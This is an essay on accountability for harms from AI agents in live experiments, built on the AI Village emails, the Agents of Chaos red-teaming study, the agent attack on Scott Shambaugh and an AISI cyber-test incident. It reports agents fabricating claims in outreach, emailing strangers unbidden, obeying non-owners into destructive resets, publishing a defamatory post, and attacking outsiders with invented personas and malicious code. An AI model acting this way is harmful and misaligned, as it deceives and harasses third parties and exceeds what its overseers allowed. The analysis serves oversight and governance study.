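# Accountability for harms from autonomous AI agents run in research experiments

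## An unwanted email on Christmas Day, and the parties behind it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. Researchers study agents by giving them goals and watching what they do. Some experiments take place in closed or simulated environments, while others give the agent live access, meaning that it can send email, post on forums and open accounts on the real internet. Agents with live access have spammed, deceived and attacked third parties, meaning people and organisations affected by an agent without having agreed to take part in the experiment.

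Accountability for harm from an AI agent is the duty to explain the harm, repair it and bear its consequences. That duty could fall on the researchers who ran the agent, the organisation behind them, the company that trained the model, or the online services the agent used. All of these parties had a part in an incident in December 2025, when an agent in an experiment called the AI Village emailed a thank-you note to the programmer Rob Pike. The email did little harm, but the project publishes its logs, so outsiders can see who decided what.

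### The AI Village

Sage, a small American charity, runs the AI Village through AI Digest, its website explaining AI capabilities to the public. Every weekday since 1 April 2025, agents built on models from competing companies have worked in the Village on goals that the staff set, such as raising money for charity, running a merchandise shop or organising an event in a park. Shoshannah Tekofsky writes in the project's February 2026 retrospective, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, that the project exists because ordinary benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions and don't show what a model will do with a computer, an internet connection and a vague instruction. Between April and December 2025, the team set 16 goals for 19 models. Each agent had its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and a group chat with the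 other agents.

In *How the AI Village works*, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, describes the loop that every agent follows. The model receives a prompt with a description of its situation, its notes from earlier sessions and the latest events in the Village. It replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a line of text. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt. The staff usually send one message to launch a goal and one to four more over the week. They avoid stepping in because they want to watch the agents act alone.

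### A warning in the autumn

On 20 October 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline, the agents received the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. From 3 November their goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. Both times they built something and then promoted it by email. Four of Anthropic's Claude models attempted about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists within two weeks, as Tekofsky reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post of 21 November. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a human being. (The post at first had the agents sending 300 emails. The project later changed this to "attempted".)

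The agents had made a tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down twice, in separate replies to two agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The other agents repeated and exaggerated this over dozens of emails, until they were claiming that Heifer had adopted the tool and was deploying it worldwide. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a version claiming that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The agents also sent the games journalists made-up player numbers and testimonials from teachers who did not exist.

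Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sent seven emails, all of them truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven but made up some of the same things as the Claude models. All the agents had the same staff, goals and tools, but the evidence is too thin to attribute the difference to the companies that trained them. By Tekofsky's account, the Claude models in the puzzle-game campaign typically began making false claims only after five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped too early to do the same. The Village also runs just one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so nobody can separate the effects of a model's training from those of its history there.

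The November post treated the episode mainly as a question about whether models lie. The agents kept their email accounts, and the team did not add a rule against writing to strangers until the end of December.

### The email to Rob Pike

Binksmith gave the ten agents their Christmas goal on 22 December. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he told them to spend the week doing as many kind things as they could, the more wonderful the better, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. He recommended pursuing many different directions in parallel. The message set no limit on contacting strangers, and the confirmation rule more or less required the agents to contact someone.

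The agents verified only that their emails had been sent. They checked for Gmail's confirmation notice and then looked for the message in the sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, while the project's summary mentions a single warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened next from the public logs. Pike is a co-creator of the programming language Go and of UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. In the first log entry that named him, at 18:37 UTC on 25 December, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 recorded that it had found his email address. Its session ended before it could write anything, so it typed the subject line in a second session and, when that ended too, the body in a third. No human reviewed the draft before the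 agent recorded the message as sent at 18:43. The agent had already written that morning to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, both creators of well-known programming languages, and it immediately began looking for a fourth recipient.

The email thanked Pike for four decades of work. It came from an address at the project's own domain and was signed with "Claude Opus 4.5" and the project's name. It included a notice that the sender was an AI system and that conversations with it are published online by default, so an objection sent in reply would also be published unless someone made an exception. Pike posted a screenshot on the social network Bluesky with a furious, obscene reply, and said he could not remember when he had last been so angry.

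Others objected by email. Dan Abramov, a software developer, asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not kind, and to confirm that it had. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." Both complaints went to an agent's inbox, so Abramov had to ask the agent to pass his on. It is hard to say how much the two messages influenced the staff, because their timing is unclear. The project's summary, which was written by a language model and warns of possible errors, places both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day. If that is UTC, as the other entries suggest, it is 18 minutes before the email to van Rossum was sent. An agent also remarked that the complaints supported "Adam's new policy", so the agents probably read them after the rules had changed.

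### What the project changed

Binksmith replied to Willison publicly. He wrote that the team had not really grappled with the matter because the agents had not been emailing many people until recently. The team had now added an instruction against unsolicited email to the agents' prompt, and he said it probably should have done so during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. Hawking reported in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith maintained that observing the agents was valuable. On 26 December he barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. Some of them turned to preparing contributions to open-source software, and 37 minutes later he ruled that out as well.

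Willison objected to letting agents, which everyone expects to make mistakes, write to real people without human review. At first he also thought an instruction was a poor remedy when the team could have closed the email accounts. He then noticed that closing them would not be enough, since an agent with free use of a browser can register for webmail elsewhere. The February 2026 retrospective went further than Binksmith had. Tekofsky wrote in it that all of these events "could have been foreseen", although the team could not easily have predicted how severe any failure would be or what form it would take.

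By June 2026 the team required agents to get staff approval before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people. Agents submit the recipient and the text through an approval tool, and staff approve only outreach that should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. The arrangement still depends on agents obeying, because an agent whose request is refused is only instructed not to go ahead, and Binksmith describes no technical block to stop it. There is also more activity to supervise. The Village ran 11 agents for four hours a day at the end of 2025, and Kozobarich counted 27 running for eight hours in 2026, which is about five times as many agent-hours.

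Agents need no approval to answer people who wrote first, or to contact AI systems outside the Village. Under the second exemption, agents directed most of their promotion during the 2026 charity goal at other AIs, as *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) recounts, and a Claude Opus agent joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. It had written 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. A rule based on value to the human recipient does not cover whoever runs and pays for such a site.

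### Who controlled what

The same set of parties recurs in nearly every experiment with live access, though sometimes one organisation fills two of the roles.

| Party | In the Pike case | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter: the person or team that sets the agent's goal, tools and limits and starts and stops the run | Binksmith and the Village team | The wording of the goal, the email accounts, the prompt, and whether a human read drafts |
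| Hosting organisation: the body under whose name and resources the experiment runs | Sage | Staff, budget, and the conditions for running the project at all |
| Funder | Open Philanthropy and smaller donors | Whether to pay, and on what terms |
| Model developer: the company that trained the model | Anthropic | How the model tends to behave, and the terms on which customers may use it |
| Platform: a service the agent acts through | Google (Gmail) and GitHub, a site for sharing code | Who may hold an account, how much it may send, and when to suspend it |
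| Third party | Pike and the other recipients | Nothing until the email arrived |

At Sage, almost the same people run the experiment and the organization that hosts it. The team had three people in mid-2025, according to AI Digest's fundraising page *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, and Binksmith both directed the charity and set goals for the agents. At a university, a researcher's department or an ethics board might have asked about the recipients before the run began, but Sage had nobody who was similarly independent of the experiment.

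The funders had influence but little say over what happened in any particular week. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $550,000 to Sage for public explainers and demonstrations of AI capabilities. Joel Becker, who gave through the funding site Manifund, wanted his donation to go to the Village but left the team free to decide otherwise. One critic on the forum Hacker News, da_grift_shift, still traced the emails from AI Digest to Sage and from Sage to its main funder, and listed educators, charities and after-school care programmes among the emails' recipients.

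Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. Willison saw several comments from people outraged that the company would email strangers, which he blamed on the signature, because a message from "Claude Opus 4.5" looks like it comes from the company that makes Claude. Anthropic did train the model, which responded to an invitation to be kind by sending bulk email. Agents running on other companies' models did much the same that week. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote to the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers.

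The discussion barely mentioned the platforms, but they had power over the agents. Reddit had banned one Village agent in 2025 and Twitter had suspended another. When the agents tried to recruit volunteers for a study, websites' tests for screening out bots slowed them down. Gmail handled the Christmas emails like any others.

Recipients had the least control and often the least information. In a thread titled *Tagged for OEG Connect*, on a forum for people in open education, a member tried to work out what the AI Village is after GPT-5.2 sent a thank-you note to one of their organisation's contact addresses. The member could not tell whether the agents wrote their posts independently. The Village's viewers and donors, and people who email an agent to ask for an interview, can be harmed too, but unlike these recipients, they chose to have some involvement with the project.

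### Three kinds of harm

The autumn emails and the Christmas emails harmed people in different ways. The autumn emails put NGOs and journalists at risk of deception, in the sense of believing something false because of what an agent told them, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did. The Heifer story contained no such statement, but a charity that believed it would have been just as misled.

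The email to Pike deceived nobody, since the sender's address, signature and closing notice all identified it as the work of an AI. Pike himself gave readers less warning in the 1980s. According to Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond*, he designed a program that posted computer-generated messages to an online discussion group for single people under a human-sounding name, and many readers took the author for a real person.

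The email took up Pike's time and attention. The harm from one such email is trivial, but the total can be large, because sending takes an agent almost no effort while every recipient has to read, judge and delete. By September 2026 the problem had spread well beyond research. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes iLands, a commercial service whose users' agents email strangers to offer paid work. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received about 40 of these emails in a week. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports a more severe version of the problem among volunteers who maintain open-source software. After a maintainer named Shambaugh turned away an agent's report because his project did not accept submissions from agents, the agent reportedly accused him of ego and insecurity,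 but it apologised the next day.

Intrusion or damage covers the most serious cases, in which an agent enters a computer system without permission, or destroys or alters something that belongs to someone else. The Village's emails involved neither. The closest concern was privacy, because the agents tracked down addresses that some developers had left off their public profiles.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

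Asking who was responsible for the email to Pike can mean any of four things. One is who caused it. Nearly everyone involved did, so causation alone cannot settle who should answer for it. The email required Binksmith's goal, Sage's accounts, the model's choice of what to do with them, and Gmail. The donors were also part of the causal chain. The model's choice mattered because the goal did not require sending email; when the agents divided up the work, Gemini 3 Pro planned to fix bugs in open-source code.

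Blame is narrower and applies to a person who did something they should not have done, given what they knew and what they could have done instead. The case against the Village team is that the autumn emails had shown a month earlier what the agents would do with Gmail and a goal that rewarded outreach, and that Binksmith conceded the rule came late. In the team's favour, it had expected people to mind much less than they did, and misjudging how they would react to a thank-you note is a minor mistake. Whether Anthropic was also at fault depends on how much restraint a developer should train into a model that other people will direct.

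An organisation can be accountable for an accident that none of its staff could have prevented. It can still owe an explanation and a remedy, just as a shop answers for a customer's fall on its wet floor before anyone knows who spilled the water. Sage explained the episode well. It had published logs detailed enough for a stranger to reconstruct events minute by minute, and Binksmith answered criticism within about a day. A remedy is harder to provide when the loss is a few minutes of attention, spread over hundreds of people.

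Liability is the part of accountability that a court can enforce. It requires a legal duty, a harm the law recognises, and a defendant the injured person can sue. One unwanted thank-you email would rarely meet those conditions, though a damaged computer system might.

The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, combined several of these questions in his apology to Sebo. He wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was just as real and the company had added a way to unsubscribe. Tang was denying that any human had chosen to send the messages while accepting that his company had to act on them. His statement did not address someone's decision to design the service so that agents have to find money for the computing that keeps them running.

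## The view that whoever runs the experiment answers for the agent

Some people think that whoever sets an agent running answers for what it does. They would give little weight to Kaixin Tang's statement that no human had orchestrated the iLands emails. In research, their view makes the experimenter and the hosting organisation fully responsible, because no one else can both set the agent's goal, tools and degree of access and stop the run at any moment. The experimenter and the organisation also gain publications, data, attention or donations from the run, while strangers bear a risk they never agreed to.

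Willison concluded from the email to Rob Pike that reaching out to a stranger and taking up their time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". No person chose Pike as a recipient or wrote the message. Plenty of other email goes out without a person approving each message, but somebody chose the mailing list and wrote the text. If an experimenter removes the point at which a person would have decided, it is hard to see how the absence of a decision could excuse them.

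Some recent academic work reaches a similar conclusion. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns some responsibility to everyone involved, including whoever builds the model into an agent, but gives the agent's owner the ultimate responsibility. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) compares the user to a person who delegates authority to a representative. It holds that users remain responsible for foreseeable actions and can never pass that responsibility entirely to the model provider or the toolmaker. Most people may intuitively agree, though they can also blame the wrong person. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judging a harm done by a team of humans and AI shift responsibility towards the human because they see the AI as confined to its assigned role.

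### Employees, animals and explosives

The law has long made some people pay for harm caused by someone or something else. Writers on AI agents borrow several of these legal models, which also work as arguments about fairness, whether or not a court would accept them.

The most common comparison is with an employer, who pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The usual justification is that the employer directs the work, profits from it and can better afford the loss. All of this applies to an experimenter backed by a funded organisation. Employers can also be liable when an employee disobeys instructions while doing the job, so forbidding the act in the prompt would not automatically excuse the experimenter. But the employer's liability depends on the employee having done wrong, and an AI agent is not a person who can commit a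 wrong. Unlike an agent, an employee also has their own reasons to behave, because they have a salary and a reputation to lose.

An agent that had attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the charting library matplotlib, made a similar objection in February 2026. Shambaugh quotes its comment in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the prompt. But an operator has more power than a boss, since they can delete an agent within minutes without needing a reason.

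Keepers of wild animals pay for the injuries their animals cause, however careful they were. Under the traditional English and American rule for dogs, which lawyers nickname "one free bite", owners pay without proof of carelessness only if they knew the dog was dangerous. Unlike the comparison with employees, the comparison with dogs doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent itself did wrong. It also suits a project that has had a warning, as the AI Village had with its autumn emails. But it understates the role of experimenters, who give the agent a goal and an email account. Past behaviour is also a better guide with dogs than with agents, because a project can switch to a newly released model that has no record in the same set-up.

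A company that blasts rock must pay for the damage it causes even if it took every precaution. American law generally reserves this rule for uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm despite reasonable care. The same reasoning would apply to an experiment that takes an agent capable of breaking into computers, switches off its safeguard filters (the separate systems that block dangerous behaviour in public products), and gives it live access. It does not apply to an experiment in which agents send thank-you notes, and it will apply to fewer experiments as agents become common.

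Dog ownership is probably the best of these models for most live experiments, because it makes the experimenter's responsibility depend on what they already knew about agents of that kind.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the main objection in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people answer only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, who has control depends on the operating manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

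A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves battery power and then collides with a child. The parents did not tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer could not have known that it would. He does not count such errors as defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them, and that society must either give up the machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

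The argument needs adjusting for today's agents, because the underlying model usually stays fixed during an experiment while the agent's notes accumulate, and some agents can rewrite their own instructions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that the gap also exists for these agents, because no user, developer or deployer has complete control over their behaviour.

Complete control is a demanding condition for responsibility. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day does not control where the sparks go, but is still responsible if they burn the neighbour's shed. They only needed to foresee that kind of harm. Similarly, the AI Village team did not need to foresee the email to Rob Pike, only that more strangers would get email they didn't want. Researchers also have less excuse for being surprised than the parents in Matthias's example, who bought a toy and expected it to behave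 like one. Experimenters run an agent because they don't know what it will do, which is a reason to limit beforehand whom it can reach. Matthias leaves some room for this reply, granting in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without a proper warning about their dangers.

The reply depends on how broadly one describes the harm. It is always foreseeable that an agent may upset somebody, so no experimenter could meet a standard based on that description, and it would not distinguish careful experimenters from careless ones. Shambaugh called the attack on him the first of its kind. If he was right, an operator who had set an agent to fix software bugs could fairly say that they had not considered the possibility of character assassination.

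Maximilian Kiener's reply in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) does not depend on fault. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive on. The child's parents can demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused a harm and whose activity obliged them to guard against harm of that type, even if they did guard against it. Kiener argues that when someone fails to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today, for example, owes them a trip tomorrow, or at least an apology.

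Most philosophers don't recognise this as a genuine form of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument, but his theory fits the fact that recipients of agents' emails tend to want someone to explain the emails and stop them. The theory gives less support to the view that the experimenter alone should answer, because the programmers, testers and users of a self-driving lorry might all meet his condition. He therefore expects many responsible people where Matthias expects none. Matthias has since told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

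Neither philosopher shows that the experimenter should pay. Under Kiener's theory, a person who took due care owes an answer but not necessarily compensation. Matthias observes that society already covers the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and gives the example of a Mars rover that falls into a hole in a sandstorm. But the rover belonged to the space agency that sent it, whereas an agent may wreck a stranger's computer. If no fund exists to cover that loss, holding nobody responsible means in practice that the stranger pays. If the experimenter and the stranger are both blameless, it seems fairer for the experimenter to pay, because the experimenter chose to take the risk and hoped to gain from it. An organisation can promise to pay on those terms before the run starts, without admitting guilt.

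### An agent that obeyed the wrong person

So far the argument has assumed that an agent works for the person who set it up. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when other people can give it instructions too. In February 2026 they set up agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer, a memory and messaging services. The six agents they name each had their own virtual machine, email and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave by talking to them. The team was looking for possible failures, so its eleven case studies don't show how often they happen.

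In the first, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent owned by her colleague Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash let slip that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it raised the possibility of resetting its whole email set-up, asked her to confirm, and went ahead once she had. Chris had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The email itself was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, so the reset had not even protected the secret. (In their discussion Shapira and colleagues say that Ash deleted the "entire mail server", but their case report describes the loss of only the local set-up.)

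Holding the owner responsible gives an odd result here, because Chris, the owner, did not ask for the reset, know about it or gain from it, and he suffered the loss. Natalie approved the reset repeatedly, though she had no authority over the agent, Ash. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with her, the agent, Chris for not restricting access, OpenClaw's developers or the model's provider. They leave the question open and conclude that responsibility in these systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

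The case is less puzzling if we separate an outsider's claim from the dispute inside the lab. If Ash had wiped a stranger's mailbox, the stranger could reasonably have complained to the people who put the agent online, and they could then have argued with Natalie about her part. They would also have had some responsibility of their own. A later web version of the study acknowledges that the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels. That choice concerned the design of the whole experiment, so the responsibility belongs more to the team that ran it than to whichever member counted as Ash's owner. Humans also initiated most of the agents' actions during the study, so there was usually a person to ask about them.

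The agents' lack of loyalty remains a difficulty. A human assistant who received Natalie's request would probably have checked with Chris. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar whose work Shapira and colleagues summarise, finds problems with applying the law of human representatives to AI agents, partly because nothing secures the agents' loyalty, they have wide discretion, and the people they act for know little about what they are doing. The agents in the study tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Chains of agents will make the problem worse. Srinivasan (2026) observes that an agent may now hand parts of its task to agents built by other companies, while most thinking about liability still assumes a single chain of command. An experimenter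 who knows about these problems can still decide who is able to talk to the agent, and should answer for that decision.

### Operators with no institution behind them

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender introduced itself as Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent, and discussed Shevlin's recent paper on AI consciousness. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Alexander Yue, a Stanford student of physics and computer science, took most of a month to come forward as the person behind the agent. He had written it in 306 lines of code, given it a memory, web access and a limited budget, and told it to decide for itself what to do. The agent also emailed a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind. Shevlin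 replied, but the agent could not read his answer.

Shevlin was more intrigued than harmed. The email identified its sender as an AI agent but not the person behind it, whereas the AI Village's emails at least named the project. Yue's instruction let the agent pick the recipients, but he was the one who decided not to set limits. Fast Company calls the agent "Stanford-built", but it describes a student's own experiment and mentions no supervisor or approval, and a university does not host everything a student builds just because the student is enrolled there.

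The attack on Shambaugh did more damage. Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month according to his post as quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), requires every code contribution to have a human behind it who understands the changes. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a solution to a task that Shambaugh had set aside for beginners to learn on, and he closed the submission. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

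The operator came forward anonymously six days later. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, they called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs, write a blog and manage its own reminders. When it reported comments from other people, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

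Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a human was posing as an agent. His estimates rest on circumstantial evidence, such as the speed of the writing and activity at all hours, and on a statement from someone with good reason to play down their own part. He also cannot tell whether the operator wrote the combative lines in the personality file or the agent added them.

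The uncertainty affects how much to blame the operator. Ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise, and an agent that had become belligerent by editing itself would be close to Matthias's learning machine. But the operator is responsible in every version, and once the attack was public, that responsibility no longer depended on predicting what the agent would do. The operator knew about the attack, told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

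During those days Shambaugh had nobody to ask for an explanation or a correction. He investigated the case himself, publishing appeals and charting the agent's activity with a method a reader had sent him. The operator's statement then gave him an explanation he could not verify and an apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Because the operator stayed anonymous, they faced few consequences. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's identity but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. The operator later deleted the agent's virtual machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). That stopped the agent but may also have destroyed the file history that could have shown who wrote what.

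A rule that the operator answers does little for a victim who cannot find the operator. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that before anyone can be held accountable, the law has to establish "Which AI Did It?" Even identifying the AI may not lead to a responsible person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner can die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind shell companies. The rules of software projects have a similar gap. Of the six open-source policies compared in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), only those of matplotlib and the compiler project LLVM cover agents acting alone. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible and don't address what happens when no human contributed.

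Several legal scholars propose closing the gap by registering agents. An article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) tests five liability doctrines on agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five fail because there is no one to hold responsible. The article proposes a system modelled on the rules for aircraft, ships and drones, in which someone must register an agent and show that they can pay for the harm it does. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes offering limited liability to encourage people to register. That might lead more operators to identify themselves, but it could also leave third parties to bear part of the loss. Neither scheme would catch an operator determined to stay hidden unless the services that agents rely on refused to serve unregistered agents.

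### The researcher's share and the organisation's

When an organisation is behind an experiment, it and the person running the experiment have to divide the responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how this normally works in regulated businesses. The organisation must comply with the rules, it acts through its employees, and each employee is responsible for what they control. An agent that decides and acts without human intervention can break the link between what the organisation does and an employee's responsibility for it, because no employee controls the particular act. But people in the organisation still control the conditions under which the agent acts, and different people control different conditions.

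The researcher controls the details of the run, including how quickly it stops when a complaint arrives. If they ignore the complaint, most of the blame is theirs. The organisation decides whether the experiment should happen and how many people will supervise it. If a university let one doctoral student oversee as many agents as the AI Village ran in 2026, the student would miss things, and the fault would lie mainly with whoever approved the arrangement.

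When an organisation approves an experiment, it can ask whom the agent might contact outside it. If it never asks, it shares the blame for any harm that follows. A researcher who conceals that an agent has live access takes on more of the blame, but the person harmed should not have to wait while the researcher and the organisation work out who misled whom. The organisation is easier to find and has more money, so it makes sense for it to deal with the claim first and settle matters with its researcher afterwards. Joint projects need to decide in advance which organisation will handle claims. *Agents of Chaos* involved people from a dozen institutions and several independent researchers, so a stranger harmed by one of its agents might not have known whom to contact.

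Insurance would let an organisation pay for serious damage without first establishing that anyone was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), ARI's report on harms from AI agents, considers how to combine such no-fault compensation with fault-based liability and market-driven governance. Under no-fault compensation, an experimenter who never bears the cost has less reason to be careful. An insurer could partly correct this by charging more for live access or refusing to cover runs that nobody monitors. Insurance would not help with a single unwanted email, which calls for a staffed complaints address and someone with the authority to stop the agent the same day.

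A lone operator has to do both jobs. A student with a few hundred lines of code cannot be expected to hire a monitoring team, and probably has no insurance that covers an agent's mistakes. These limits are a reason to give the agent less access, for example by having it draft emails for the student to read and send, but they do not reduce what the student owes to the people the agent reaches.

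## The view that the model's developer shares the responsibility

The view that developers share responsibility treats their decisions about a model as part of the cause of any harm that follows, even when they take no part in the experiment. The developer chose how to train the model, judged it ready for other people to run, and set the terms for its use. An experimenter who limits what an agent can reach is guarding against tendencies that the developer trained into it.

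Model developers were much more involved in a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) than they were in the AI Village. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Agents it was testing attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic had made the model behind most of the attacks and had let AISI run it without the usual safeguard filters.

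### The test and what went wrong

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff had given the agents open internet access to let them download tools. They had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the most that each model could do. Both choices were common among testers at the time.

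In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also wrote to other people directly. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

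The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody at AISI noticed until the 28th, when the security team saw unusual data leaving one of the machines. The team was monitoring AISI's systems in general, not this test in particular. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI told GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests for similar behaviour.

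AISI identified itself, explained what had happened and cleaned up, which was a far better response than Scott Shambaugh got from the anonymous operator whose agent had attacked him. Still, the maintainer and the suspicious member of the public had been the last safeguard in a government test that neither had agreed to join.

### Whether the model made the difference

Nine of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%) were affected, compared with one of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of its 44 runs of the other five models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine. All seven models had internet access and no filters, so these two conditions cannot explain the difference by themselves. If the runs had been independent, a split between Mythos 5 and Sol at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 50.

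But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. The nine runs could therefore be closer to one bad run that several others followed, and we could not tell from one bad run per model which model was worse. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, and those runs may not have been spread evenly across the models. A model can also have a clean record because it lacks the skill to attack anyone.

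AISI's later experiments provide stronger evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 100 scenarios in which an agent has a permitted target but could attack outsiders instead. Another AI model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran eight models through the scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

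| Model | Developer | Runs | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

These runs could not influence one another, and Mythos 5 still attacked more than eight times as often as Sol, so the model clearly matters. The company that made the model is a less reliable predictor of its attack rate, since Anthropic's models appear at both ends of the table.

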